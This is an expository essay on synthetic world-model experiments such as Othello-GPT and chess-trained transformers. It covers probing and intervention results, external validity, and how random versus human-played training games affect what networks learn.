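# Designing more realistic synthetic training settings for research on world models in language models

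## What is a synthetic world-model experiment?

A synthetic world-model experiment is a study in which researchers train a small sequence model on records from a simulated world, such as a board game or a maze, and then search the trained network for a representation of that world. The model receives only the records, such as a list of moves, and never the board. In this arrangement, called a toy setting, the researchers wrote the simulator or know its rules exactly, so they know what the board looked like after every move and can check whatever they find inside the network against it.

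Interest in toy settings comes from a dispute about large language models. Developers train these models chiefly to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that did. Models trained this way are called "web-trained" when most of their text comes from the internet, as it usually does. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes and rejects the sceptical view that such a network only matches statistical patterns in word sequences, such as how often "dog" follows "the best pet is a". The rival view is that learning to predict text well pushes a network to model the things the text is about. The dispute is hard to settle by looking inside a web-trained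 model, because nobody has a complete record of the world behind a web page to compare with what is found there. Researchers do have such a record for a game of Othello, so they can make the comparison for a model trained on Othello games.

The phrase "world model" has several senses. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting, it means a simulator. *World Models* (2026), a survey of that field, defines it as an internal model that predicts how an environment changes and how those changes depend on an agent's actions. The sense that matters for Othello is weaker. It requires only that the network represent the current state of the world, whether or not it can simulate what happens next (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025, *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*). This state is latent, meaning the training sequence never includes it explicitly.

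Their definition fits in one equation. Let w be the world, here a game in progress, and let α be the process that turns it into data, here writing down the moves. Let f₁ be the first part of the network, which turns the data into internal activations. The network contains a world model if there is a simple function g such that

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w),

where φ(w) is a simplified description of the world, here the contents of each square. In words: reading the board off the network gives the same answer as looking at the board. The word "simple" matters a great deal, since a sufficiently complicated g could manufacture almost anything. In practice the equation only has to hold to a good approximation. Notice too that the definition concerns the network's insides. A program that looked up every answer in an enormous table could predict perfectly and would still have no world model in this sense.

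### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this type is by Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*. They chose Othello because its rules are simpler than those of chess, but it still has far too many possible games to memorise.

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. On each turn, a player must place a disc on an empty square so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A player who can't make such a move passes. A disc can change colour many times in a game, but a list of moves doesn't show these changes.

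Li and colleagues generated 20 million training games of Othello by playing random legal moves. They wrote each game as a sequence of tokens, with one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc (the four centre squares are full from the start). The token for C4 did not indicate that C4 is next to B4, and the data included no description of the board, the two players or the flipping of discs.

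The model, Othello-GPT, is a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with eight layers and about 25 million parameters. It was trained only to predict the next move. Since the moves are random, there is no strategy to learn, and the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability, such as 10% each when there are ten. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes the trained network as predicting moves this way.

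Othello-GPT's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time on games outside its training data, compared with 93.29% before training. To test for memorisation, the team trained another copy on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removes a quarter of the game tree. This copy's error rate was only 0.02%. A stricter measure is the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that this probability grows with the move number and reaches 7.1% at move 58.

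### Reading the board from the activations

Good predictions alone leave open how the network makes them. The next step is to look at its activations, the numbers that it computes while it processes an input. For every move in the list, Othello-GPT keeps a vector of 512 numbers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back in:

new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP.

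Attention heads carry information from earlier moves to later ones, and the MLP is a small network that works on each position in the move sequence separately. Both add their outputs to a running total of 512 numbers at each position, called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix turns these numbers into a score for each of the 60 possible moves. If the network tracks whether E6 is black, white or empty, that information should be somewhere in the 512 numbers.

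A probe is a small classifier trained to predict the state of a square from the model's activations. Li and colleagues trained probes for all 64 squares, using the simulator's record of each square as the correct answer, and tested them on activations held back from training. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the 512 activation values, misclassified 20.4% of squares at the best layer. Nonlinear probes, which have a hidden layer of their own, reduced the error to 1.7%.

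How impressive the 1.7% figure is depends on how much the probe itself contributed to working out the board. The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could learn to compute the board from any vector that preserves the list of moves. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that this is why the original paper did not convince her.

A control with an untrained network partly answers the objection. The researchers train the same kind of probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights. A random network still passes on some information about the moves, so the control measures how well a probe can do when the network has learned nothing. On the random network, the nonlinear probe at the same layer had an error of 26.2%, so training had clearly changed something. But the control can't show that the trained network represents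 the board, because training might only have stored the moves in a form that a nonlinear probe could use more easily.

A successful linear probe changed Mitchell's mind. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same trained network but labelled each square mine, yours or empty instead of black, white or empty. Black discs counted as "mine" at odd positions in the move list and "yours" at even ones. The probe's accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

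The relabelling matters because the network codes discs relative to the player whose turn it is. If a black disc stays on E6 for several turns, its coding alternates between "mine" and "yours" with every move. A linear probe for "black" would have to interpret the same direction in the residual stream in opposite ways on odd and even moves, which a single weighted sum can't do. A nonlinear probe can, which explains the earlier results. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to every other move, which fits this coding. When a probe fails, the reason may only be that the researcher chose the wrong labels.

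Even the 75% is weaker evidence than it seems. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured how accurately one could guess the board without the network, using a crude summary of the moves that includes who placed each disc but ignores every flip. This baseline reached 80%, while Garg's own linear black/white/empty probe scored 74%, so the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. For the mine/yours labels, the corresponding baseline was 81% and the linear probe reached 99%, which closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. A probe's score means little without such a baseline, and I think the linear mine/yours result is the strongest of the purely correlational findings about Othello-GPT.

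### Changing the board from the inside

Even a perfect probe would not show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a network whose activations have two parts, where one part holds the world model and the output depends only on the other. A probe would succeed on this network even though the world model would have no effect on the output.

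Researchers test for this with an intervention. They keep the list of moves the same, change the activations so that the probe decodes a different board, and check whether the predicted moves change to match that board. Li and colleagues changed one square at a time, for instance turning E6 from white to black. They used gradient descent to adjust the activations in small steps until the probe's output changed to the new state. They had to repeat the edit at each layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers otherwise use information from before the edit.

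To score the result, they took the network's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Measured against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. The team also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This second test is stronger evidence because the network can't have memorised what follows a position that never occurs.

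Nanda and colleagues got the same effect more simply, by adding a multiple of the linear probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream. This cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and left 0.02 errors.

So Othello-GPT represents the board state in a form that a simple function can extract, and this representation affects its predictions. But the network may not always work out the board before the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from around move 30, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board does, perhaps because simpler cues are enough once the board is nearly full. Editing this representation still changed the predictions at that stage, so the network seems to use both the board state and simpler cues.

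The network's computation may also be messy. Mitchell describes follow-up work in which a group of student researchers found many narrow rules in the network, such as a neuron that updates three squares if A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are occupied. Singh and colleagues later showed that short decision trees describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. The representational definition covers only what the network represents, not how neatly it computes it, so under that definition these findings aren't evidence against a world model, though some readers take them to be. They do bear on how well the network's abilities would generalize to unfamiliar cases, such as a larger board.

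### How Othello differs from web text

All of these tests rely on ground truth from the simulator. Researchers know exactly what is on every square, what the best possible prediction is, which moves are legal after any change to the board, and everything the model trained on. They have nothing comparable for web text, which also differs from simulated data in at least six ways that could affect whether a world model forms and what it looks like.

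- The moves fix the state completely. Anyone who replays the list arrives at exactly one board. Even a pass, which the list doesn't mark, follows from the rules. A news article leaves out most of the situation it describes, and its readers have to guess at the rest.
- Every move is legal. Web pages contain misprints, false claims and lies, so a model of the world can't take each sentence at face value.
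- One set of rules applies from the first game to the last. On the web, chess sits next to draughts and English law next to French. (*MetaOthello* (2026) moves in this direction by training single networks on more than one variant of Othello.)
- Nothing is in words. Each token stands for one square and always the same one, with no synonyms, pronouns or figures of speech.
- All the games come from one program that picks moves in one way. Web text has a multitude of authors with different knowledge and different aims, and even within Othello the choice of players matters: a second network that Li and colleagues trained on human championship games made illegal top predictions 5.17% of the time.
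- Predicting legal moves requires much of the state. Whether D3 is legal depends on the discs along every line that leads away from it, and the network has to settle this for all the empty squares at once. In ordinary prose a few preceding words often suffice to predict the next one, so the training signal rewards tracking the wider situation only now and then.

The last difference deserves particular suspicion. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model "emergent" only if it can't be read directly off the network's output, because a task whose answer contains the state more or less forces the network to represent that state. Othello meets this condition because a set of legal moves doesn't reveal the colour of every disc. But legal moves still reveal more about the board than most text reveals about the situation it describes. This puts the network under strong pressure to track the board,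 which makes Othello a favourable case for finding a world model.

Li and colleagues raised the question of natural language at the end of their paper and proposed two intermediate steps. One was to examine language models whose training data happened to include game transcripts. The other was to use grammar tools to turn the states of a simulated world into sentences, which would bring the data closer to ordinary text while keeping the simulator's exact record.

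## What does it mean for a toy finding to carry over to web-trained models?

Training data that describes a simulated game in sentences would look more like web text than a list of moves does, but that wouldn't by itself show that a finding about the game also holds for web-trained models. Social scientists face the same problem when they want to draw conclusions about schools or voters from laboratory experiments. They call the degree to which a finding holds elsewhere its external validity.

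The psychologist Donald Campbell defined external validity in 1957, and Campbell and Stanley (1963) gave a fuller account of it in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*. They paired it with internal validity, which concerns whether the treatment made a difference in the case studied. External validity concerns which populations, settings, treatments and measurements the effect generalizes to. In a toy experiment, the treatment is training on the simulated data, the setting includes the size and architecture of the network, and the measurements are probes and interventions. Comparing Othello-GPT with an untrained network bears on internal validity, since it shows that training changed what a probe could read. Whether web text would do something similar to a far larger network is a question of external validity.

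Campbell and Stanley describe threats to external validity as interactions, meaning that the effect of the treatment depends on a condition the experiment kept fixed. Suppose an audience takes a 100-item test on antisemitism and then watches *Gentleman's Agreement*, a film against prejudice. The test may alert people to a message they would otherwise have missed while enjoying the love story, so the film might change attitudes only in people who took the test first. An Othello experiment may have a similar weakness. Perhaps training on move lists produces a board representation only if every move is legal, which an experiment that uses only legal moves can't reveal.

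Strictly speaking, an experiment demonstrates an effect only under the exact conditions in which it took place. Campbell and Stanley argue that researchers generalize by guessing which of those conditions matter. People who study teaching, for example, ignore the magnetic field, which they couldn't do if they were studying iron bars. Such guesses rest on a discipline's experience of what has made a difference before. Research on world models in transformers has only a few years of such experience, so any guess about which differences between Othello and web text matter is still fairly weak.

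### Why resemblance is a poor guide

People can easily equate external validity with resemblance to the target, and Campbell partly encouraged this. He and Stanley assumed that the closer events are in time, space and other measured respects, the more they tend to follow the same laws, and they asked for as much similarity to the target as internal validity allows. According to Conjointly's *Research Methods Knowledge Base*, Campbell later suggested renaming external validity "proximal similarity".

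Some similarities to web text matter much more than others. Suppose researchers replace each Othello token with a sentence such as "Black puts a disc on C5". The data now look like English, but the moves still determine the whole board, every sentence is still true, and predicting the next move takes as much knowledge of the board as before. If researchers instead keep the bare tokens and make one move in a hundred illegal, the data look nothing like prose, but they contain errors, as web text does, and those errors could well affect what a network learns.

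Psychologists reached a similar view about their own laboratories. *External Validity Is More Than Skin Deep* (1982), which draws on experiments about aggression, argues that generalization depends on the meaning participants give to a situation rather than on how lifelike it is. It also treats generalization as something to test. Gregory Mitchell (2012) examined 217 comparisons between laboratory and field results and found that agreement varied with the subfield, the topic and the size of the effect. If the same is true of toy models, one toy finding carrying over to web-trained models is little evidence that the next will.

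*Experiments and Generalized Causal Inference*, the opening chapter of a 2002 textbook that Campbell co-wrote, lists surface similarity as one of five principles that scientists use to generalize. Scientists also identify differences that don't matter, look for differences that limit the finding, interpolate or extrapolate from the values they tested, and explain how the effect comes about. An explanation would be especially useful for toy models. If a network learns the board because knowing the board reduces its prediction errors, researchers can ask how much knowing the situation in a news story would reduce errors in predicting its text.

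*Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, a chapter in the textbook by Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), states that validity is a property of inferences, not designs. So we can't judge whether the Othello experiment is externally valid until we specify what we want to infer from it. The same experiment can support one conclusion about web-trained models and be useless for another.

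An inference can also go wrong because the experiment measured something other than what the conclusion is about. Shadish and colleagues treat this separately, as a problem of construct validity. This mistake is easy to make with "world model" because the term can refer to different things. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell describes a spectrum proposed by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas. It runs from a look-up table through a map and an orrery (a mechanical model of the solar system with moving planets) to a full simulator. Only the simulator could be used to work out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were heavier. Reading the current board off a network with a probe doesn't show that the network can simulate anything, even if the training data is more realistic.

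### Four claims that might carry over

The most modest claim is that sequence models can form a world model. One example is enough to show this, and Othello-GPT is one. It refutes the view that training a network to predict the next token never gives it more than surface statistics. An experiment that refutes this view has to be realistic only in the respects the view mentions. It needs a network trained on next-token prediction and a state that the tokens don't spell out, but the data can be as artificial as the researcher likes. Othello-GPT doesn't refute a sceptic who says that web text is too patchy and unreliable to teach a network about the world, because it was trained on Othello moves.

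The public dispute includes claims about both what models trained on text could learn and what they do learn. Mitchell reports a 2022 survey in which language-processing researchers split almost evenly over whether some models trained only on text "could" understand language in a non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, claims that a large network trained to predict text *is* learning a world model. Othello-GPT offers some support for the researchers who said yes, at least if tracking a state counts towards understanding, but much less for Sutskever's claim.

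A causal claim is a claim that some feature of the data makes the representation form. One candidate is how often the next token depends on the latent state, which happens far less in prose than in Othello. To test this, researchers could add predictable filler between moves and measure how much it takes before the board representation no longer forms. For the result to carry over, the experiment has to include text where the next token depends on the state as rarely as it does in web text, or researchers have to extrapolate to that level. The experiment also has to include any other factor that might alter the effect, such as scale, because a much larger network trained on far more text might learn the state even if only one token in a thousand depends on it.

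Features of the training data can interact, which is a reason to vary several together. Campbell and Stanley complained that education researchers of the 1920s changed one variable at a time, which was too limiting for something as complicated as learning. Suppose adding either filler or illegal moves leaves the board representation intact, but adding both destroys it. Testing each feature separately would suggest that neither matters. Training four networks, one with neither feature, one with each alone, and one with both, would reveal the interaction.

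Other claims concern the form of the representation. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT represents each disc as "mine" or "yours", and that a linear probe can read this. The mine/yours coding probably reflects the game, because Othello's rules treat the two colours alike and the legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player about to move. News stories have no such symmetry, so there's little reason to expect the same coding in a model trained on them. The linearity could be more general, but it may depend on how much else the network has to represent. Othello-GPT has 512 numbers at each token position to represent one board. A web-trained model must represent grammar, topics, people and places, and it may store more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, which is called superposition. Testing claims about form therefore requires a realistic network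 with a realistic range of things to represent, and making the game's rules more lifelike may help very little.

Finally, a claim may be that a research method, such as probing or intervention, reliably detects a world model when there is one. Researchers can test this in a toy setting because they know the right answer and can check whether the method finds it. They have already found one failure this way, when the linear probe for black, white and empty squares did badly on a network that tracked the board.

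A probe can also give a false alarm by picking up a cue that merely accompanies the state. It is a trained classifier, like the network Mitchell recalls that was trained to recognise malignant skin lesions and learned to detect rulers, because photographs with a ruler in them were more often of malignant lesions. To find out how often this happens with probes, researchers need networks that they know lack the representation as well as networks that have it. The tests should also include the obstacles that the method would meet in a web-trained model, such as crowded activations and uncertainty about which labels to use, but the world can be as artificial as Othello.

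### Must an experiment resemble the world?

In 1983 the psychologist Douglas Mook defended laboratory studies against the charge that their samples and settings were too artificial to generalize. He replied that researchers often don't intend to generalize in that way. They may run an experiment to test a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, or to show that something can occur, even if it rarely does. Mook feared that a misplaced concern with external validity would lead people to dismiss good research.

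Campbell and Stanley, who developed the concept of external validity, partly agreed. They pointed out that physics and chemistry advanced without attention to representativeness, and that artificial conditions often let scientists separate variables that occur together in nature. The 2002 textbook also accepts experiments meant only to show that an effect is possible and how it works.

Mook also argued that artificiality can strengthen a generalization when the artificial conditions make the effect harder to produce. Othello-GPT's task was harder than a language model's in one respect, since it received bare tokens and no description of a board. In most other respects, such as the absence of illegal moves, its task was easier. Othello's artificiality therefore makes the finding stronger evidence that a network can track a board without being given a description of one, but weaker evidence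 that a network would track the situation behind ordinary prose.

Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, goes further and argues that resemblance can make a test worse. Suppose a freeway is wet, either because it rained or because someone washed it. Wet streets in a nearby town resemble the wet freeway, but either explanation can account for them. Wet leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree look nothing like a freeway, yet they fit rain far better than washing. The more closely a new observation resembles the old one, the more likely both explanations are to account for it.

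Both world models and surface statistics can explain a web-trained model's fluent answers, so more fluent answers to ordinary questions wouldn't help decide between them. The test of Othello-GPT on boards that no legal game can reach comes closer to distinguishing the two explanations, since memorised continuations can't explain the model's success there.

Chow adds that doubts about whether a theory applies to a new situation need a theoretical reason, beyond the fact that the situation is different. Someone who objects that web text is messier than Othello therefore has to explain why the messiness would matter. One explanation, which researchers can test, is that false sentences make tracking the state less useful for prediction, so a network will learn to do it less well.

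Neel Nanda, who led the linear-probe study of Othello-GPT, complains that people drawn to elegant theory write detailed proposals for toy-model research that never include checking whether the same thing happens in real language models. He considers this a crucial mistake because real models are so much messier. His own work on Othello shows that he doesn't object to toy models as such.

The two arguments mostly concern different claims. Mook's applies to the claim that sequence models can form a world model, which requires no test on a web-trained model. It also applies to weaker versions of the other three claims: that a feature of the data can make a difference, that a representation can be linear, and that a probe can miss a representation. Nanda's complaint applies when researchers go further and claim something about what web-trained models do, or about how reliably a method works on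 them. Neither argument justifies showing only that something can happen and then writing as though it does happen in web-trained models.

Nanda's check is hard to carry out because researchers need something like a probe to find out whether a web-trained model represents a situation linearly, and how far they can trust probes on such a model is itself an open question. Testing the model on a narrow set of prompts may also mislead them, because a direction that seems to represent one thing on those prompts may respond to something else on others. In practice, then, researchers need to address the claim about methods first, because without some reason to trust the method on crowded, messy networks, both positive and negative results are hard to interpret.

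### Four parts of ground truth

Making a toy setting more realistic usually means losing some ground truth. "Ground truth" covers four separate things, and a setting can lose one and keep the rest. A single Othello position can show what each provides.

Black's discs start on D4 and E5, and White's on D5 and E4. Black opens with C5, which traps the white disc on D5 and turns it black. It is now White's turn, and this is the middle of the board:

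| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | | | | | |
| **4** | | legal | black | white | |
| **5** | | black | black | black | |
| **6** | | legal | | legal | |

The state labels are the simulator's record of what is on each square. The network has received only the token C5, with no label for D5. D5 is black in the simulator's record, so researchers can train a probe on that label and check its answers. They can also see which squares are informative. Anyone who ignored flips would call D5 white but still get the other four discs right, so a probe has to be right about squares like D5 to show that the network tracks flips. Claims about form depend heavily on these labels, since researchers compare forms by relabelling the same squares.

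The best possible prediction is one third each for C4, C6 and E6, because the moves are random. This gives a stricter test than legality. Suppose a network gives C4 a probability of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. All of its predictions are legal, but it hasn't matched the process that produced the data. The usual measure of error is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the move actually played. The lowest possible average here is ln 3, or about 1.099, and this network's average is

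(ln 2 + ln 4 + ln 4) / 3 ≈ 1.155.

The difference of 0.057 is error that better learning could remove. Researchers who compare two sets of training data need this figure to tell whether a network did worse or had less predictable data.

Researchers also know the result of changing the state. If they change only D5 to white, White has five legal moves: B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5, each with a probability of 20%. C6 is no longer legal because it no longer traps a black disc. No legal game leads to this board, but the simulator can still work out the moves. So when researchers edit D5 in the network's activations, they know that C6 should disappear from the predictions and that B5, D3 and F5 should appear. For a story in which someone leaves the kitchen, a reader could name some continuations that would stop making sense if she had stayed, but nobody could calculate the new probabilities. Without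 a known result, researchers can show that a representation affects the output, but they will find it much harder to tell whether the effect is correct.

Researchers who know all of the training data can better judge whether a correct prediction is evidence of a world model. About a quarter of 20 million random games open with C5, so this exact position appeared around five million times in Othello-GPT's training data. The model could have learned the three legal replies by counting, so predicting them correctly is no evidence of a world model. The same predictions would be much stronger evidence if they came from the copy trained without any games that open with C5. Researchers who control the training data can also remove or alter part of it and retrain the model, and causal claims depend on this.

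If researchers replaced the random games with games between people, they would keep three of the four parts. The simulator could still label every square and work out the legal moves after any change, and researchers could still keep every training game on file. But nobody knows how likely a particular player was to choose C4 over E6, so researchers could no longer calculate the best possible prediction.

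## Should the games come from people, engines or random play?

When researchers switch from random games to games between people, they no longer know the best possible prediction, and what a network can learn also changes. In random games every legal move is equally likely, so a move that never follows a common position is almost certainly illegal. In curated games, which people or engines play to win, a move may be missing because it is illegal or just because it is bad.

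The Othello position after C5 shows how strongly each source teaches the rules. White can reply with C4, C6 or E6. Suppose that good players choose C4 only 1% of the time, and that a network gives it 0.1%, almost as if it were illegal, but gets the balance between the other two right. The mistake adds the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over the three moves to the average prediction error, where *p* is a move's true probability and *q* is the network's:

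random games: ⅓ ln(0.3333/0.001) + ⅔ ln(0.3333/0.4995) ≈ 1.67

good players' games: 0.01 ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014

The random games offer over a hundred times as much error for training to remove.

Tracking the board still helps a network trained on curated games, because predicting a good move usually takes more knowledge of the position than predicting a legal one. Curated games are also closer to web text, because people write what seems worth writing. A sentence that nobody writes could be false, or true but too dull to mention, just as a move missing from curated games could be illegal or merely weak.

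### Early comparisons

Li and colleagues trained their second Othello network on 80% of a set of 140,526 championship games from two websites. The random dataset was nearly 180 times larger than this training set. The championship network made more illegal predictions than the random-game network, and probes recovered the board from it less accurately: the best nonlinear probe misclassified 9.4% of squares, compared with 1.7% for the random-game network and about 26% for an untrained one. The championship network may have done worse because its games were strategic or because it had so few of them.

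Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argued that checking one predicted move at a time can hide how little a network has learned. Their example is a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs tall, in which players may use any column that isn't full. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 doesn't track the board at all, but its predictions are valid in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full.

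They therefore tested longer continuations, and counted a network as allowing a continuation if it gave every step a probability above a threshold, normally 1%. A network should allow the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state, which they call compression. If the histories lead to different states, it should allow some continuations after one but not the other, which they call distinction.

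Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each training sequence listed an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. The pickup and drop-off points for two of the three datasets came from real taxi records, but a program generated all the routes. One of these two datasets used shortest paths, and the other used shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, to imitate traffic. The third used random walks from random starting points. The table also shows how often a network completed a valid route when the researchers replaced 10% of its turns with random legal ones.

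| Training routes | Tokens | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 120 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Perturbed shortest paths | 1.7 billion | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

All three networks predicted a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, so the usual test would have missed these differences.

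The amount of data doesn't explain these differences well. The perturbed-path network had 14 times as many tokens as the shortest-path network and about 17 times as many parameters, but it did no better overall. It also processed more tokens in total than the random-walk network (about 8.4 billion against 4.7 billion), because it made five passes over its data while the random-walk network made one.

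But the tests favour training on random walks. The test histories are random walks, and detours send the driver down streets that an efficient route would avoid. The 1% threshold is also a problem because a network that gives a legal but pointless turn a lower probability than that gets the same mark as one that hasn't learned the street exists. Lowering the threshold to one in a million raised the shortest-path network's compression score from 0.10 to 0.70, but its distinction recall rose only from 0.18 to 0.29, so the threshold can't explain the whole gap.

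Random walks are limited too, because they can teach a network which turns exist but not how to find short routes. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used random routes for the same Manhattan benchmark, and therefore limited the evaluation to trips of at most 50 steps.

Vafa and colleagues also ran their tests on the two Othello networks from Li's team. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. Replacing 1% of moves with random legal ones cut the championship network's share of fully legal games from 100% to 66%, while the random-game network stayed at 99%. These were the original networks, so they still differed in dataset size as well as in the source of their games.

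### Two results that complicate the picture

Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) found the reverse in checkers. In *CheckersGPT*, they trained networks on either 22,607 human games or 16 million random ones, then had the networks generate games. After 600,000 training steps, the eight-layer network trained on human games generated only legal games, with 4,808 legal moves in 100 games. The network trained on random games made only around a hundred legal moves.

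Copying could explain the human-game result. At 100 sequences per step, training made about 2,650 passes over the human games, enough for a network with 25 million parameters to memorise many of them. Joshi and colleagues report no check for copied games. The random-game network's poor result is harder to explain, especially since probes read the board from it about as well as from the human-game network (87.2% of squares at the best layer, against 86.6%, with about 76% for an untrained network). The random-game network seems to have represented much of the board without being able to write out a legal game, but an intervention would be needed to tell whether it used that representation.

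In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that the championship Othello network had seen too few games. He trained chess networks on 16 million human games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many as the larger of the two Othello collections. The bigger network, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. A linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, even though each square had 13 possible states, compared with three in Othello.

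The network also used this representation. Karvonen picked a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations. This edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board with the piece missing from 40.5% to 92.0%. So human games can produce a world model that affects predictions, and the size of the dataset is a plausible reason for the weak championship result. Karvonen didn't train a matching network on random chess games, so his experiment can't show which source is better.

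### Searching for illegal replies

The largest comparison so far is by Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*. They asked whether chess networks are sound, meaning that they never predict an invalid next step after a valid sequence. If *W*(*s*) is the set of legal moves after a sequence *s*, and *m*(*s*) is the move that the network picks, a sound network satisfies

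*m*(*s*) ∈ *W*(*s*) for every valid *s* after which the game continues.

A network is sound if every move it picks is legal, so a single illegal pick disproves soundness. This definition suits curated games because a sound network may ignore any number of other legal moves, so avoiding blunders doesn't count as ignorance of the rules. It also needs no probability threshold.

Balogh and Jelasity used six datasets. Three contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random games. The other three were Millionbase-500k, a set of high-quality games; Stockfish-8M, in which the chess engine Stockfish played engines of varying strength; and Lichess-16M, a set of human games.

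They trained four networks on each dataset, 24 in all. One learned to predict the next token. Another learned to give equal probability to every legal option at each step, which removes strategy from the target even when the positions come from human games. The other two used these same objectives but were trained together with a linear probe that learned to predict the board state.

To look for illegal replies, the researchers continued 1,000 of each network's own training games after the first ten moves. An adversary played White and always moved legally, while the network played Black by choosing its most probable move. The strongest adversary looked one step ahead and picked the move that gave some illegal reply the highest probability. Others picked moves at random, picked the moves to which the network gave the lowest probability, or tried to make the board probe as wrong as possible.

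None of the 24 networks was sound. With ordinary next-token training, the strongest adversary succeeded in 97.2% of games against the Random-10M network and about 38.5% against the Lichess-16M network. A variant that added up the probabilities of all illegal replies succeeded in 99.4% of games against Random-10M, 64.4% against Stockfish-8M and 48.1% against Lichess-16M. Another 24 networks with the Llama architecture gave the same ordering, but the strongest adversary succeeded more often against Lichess-16M, in 65.9% of games.

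These results may not mean that human games teach the rules better, even though they seem to reverse the Othello finding. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the Lichess network was merely good at staying in familiar positions. When they started games from random legal openings, the strongest adversary's success rate rose to 66.7% after 20 random moves, 78.5% after 40 and 86.4% after 60. They concluded that the network hadn't learned the abstract rules of chess.

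It certainly hadn't learned them perfectly, but the increase has other possible causes. The random openings were at least twice as long as the original ones, so their length may have contributed as well as their unfamiliarity. Karvonen's results suggest that random openings may also lead a network to predict weak play, which could make games longer and give an adversary more chances. His network's win rate against Stockfish's lowest level fell from 69.6% to 16.7% when games began with 20 random moves, and his skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as the work of weak players.

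### Do the networks use the board that a probe finds?

Balogh and Jelasity also concluded that the board states they decoded had no causal role in predicting the next token in most of their networks. If a network relied on the decoded board, confusing the probe should lead to illegal moves. The adversary that tried to confuse the probe made it much less accurate, but won only 54.1% of games against Random-10M, while an adversary that moved at random won 67.3%. Only 14.4% of the illegal moves it drew from Random-10M, and 19.3% of those from Lichess-16M, were legal on the decoded board, so the probe's mistakes can't explain most of them.

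Training the probe together with the network didn't help either. It raised the probe's accuracy on Random-10M from 95.5% to almost 100%, but the strongest adversary still won 97.6% of games. Balogh and Jelasity also found that the changes to the activations that would most improve the probe's answer were nearly at right angles to those that would most improve the next-token prediction.

Karvonen's edits most likely succeeded despite this result because the two studies looked at different layers. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, where the network has almost finished computing its prediction. Karvonen edited an eight-layer network one layer at a time. After edits at the fifth layer, 85.5% of moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 42.5% after edits at the last layer and 41.0% with no edit. A network may well use a board representation halfway through its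 computation and leave an unused copy at the end. The evidence against a causal role is therefore good for the last layer, but it barely applies to the middle ones, where Balogh and Jelasity didn't run the same test.

### Do random games teach the rules better?

Balogh and Jelasity's datasets include two pairs of roughly equal size, which the early Othello comparison lacked. The table below covers ordinary next-token training. Its last column gives a rough rate of illegal moves per reply. It divides the share of games that a random mover won because the network made an illegal move by the network's average number of replies per game. This adjusts for game length and excludes other failures, such as predicting that an unfinished game is over.

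| Training data | Tokens | Legal moves on unseen games of the same type | Games lost to a random mover | Illegal moves per 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-500k | 98 million | 96.34% | 95.4% | 15 |
| Millionbase-500k | 76 million | 96.40% | 82.3% | 22 |
| Random-10M | 2.0 billion | 99.86% | 67.3% | 1.7 |
| Lichess-16M | 2.3 billion | 99.85% | 10.7% | 1.9 |

Within each pair, the networks are almost equally good at predicting legal moves in the type of game they trained on. Enlarging the dataset makes far more difference than changing its source. That fits Karvonen's explanation of the championship Othello result and weakens the case that strategic games are inherently bad for learning rules.

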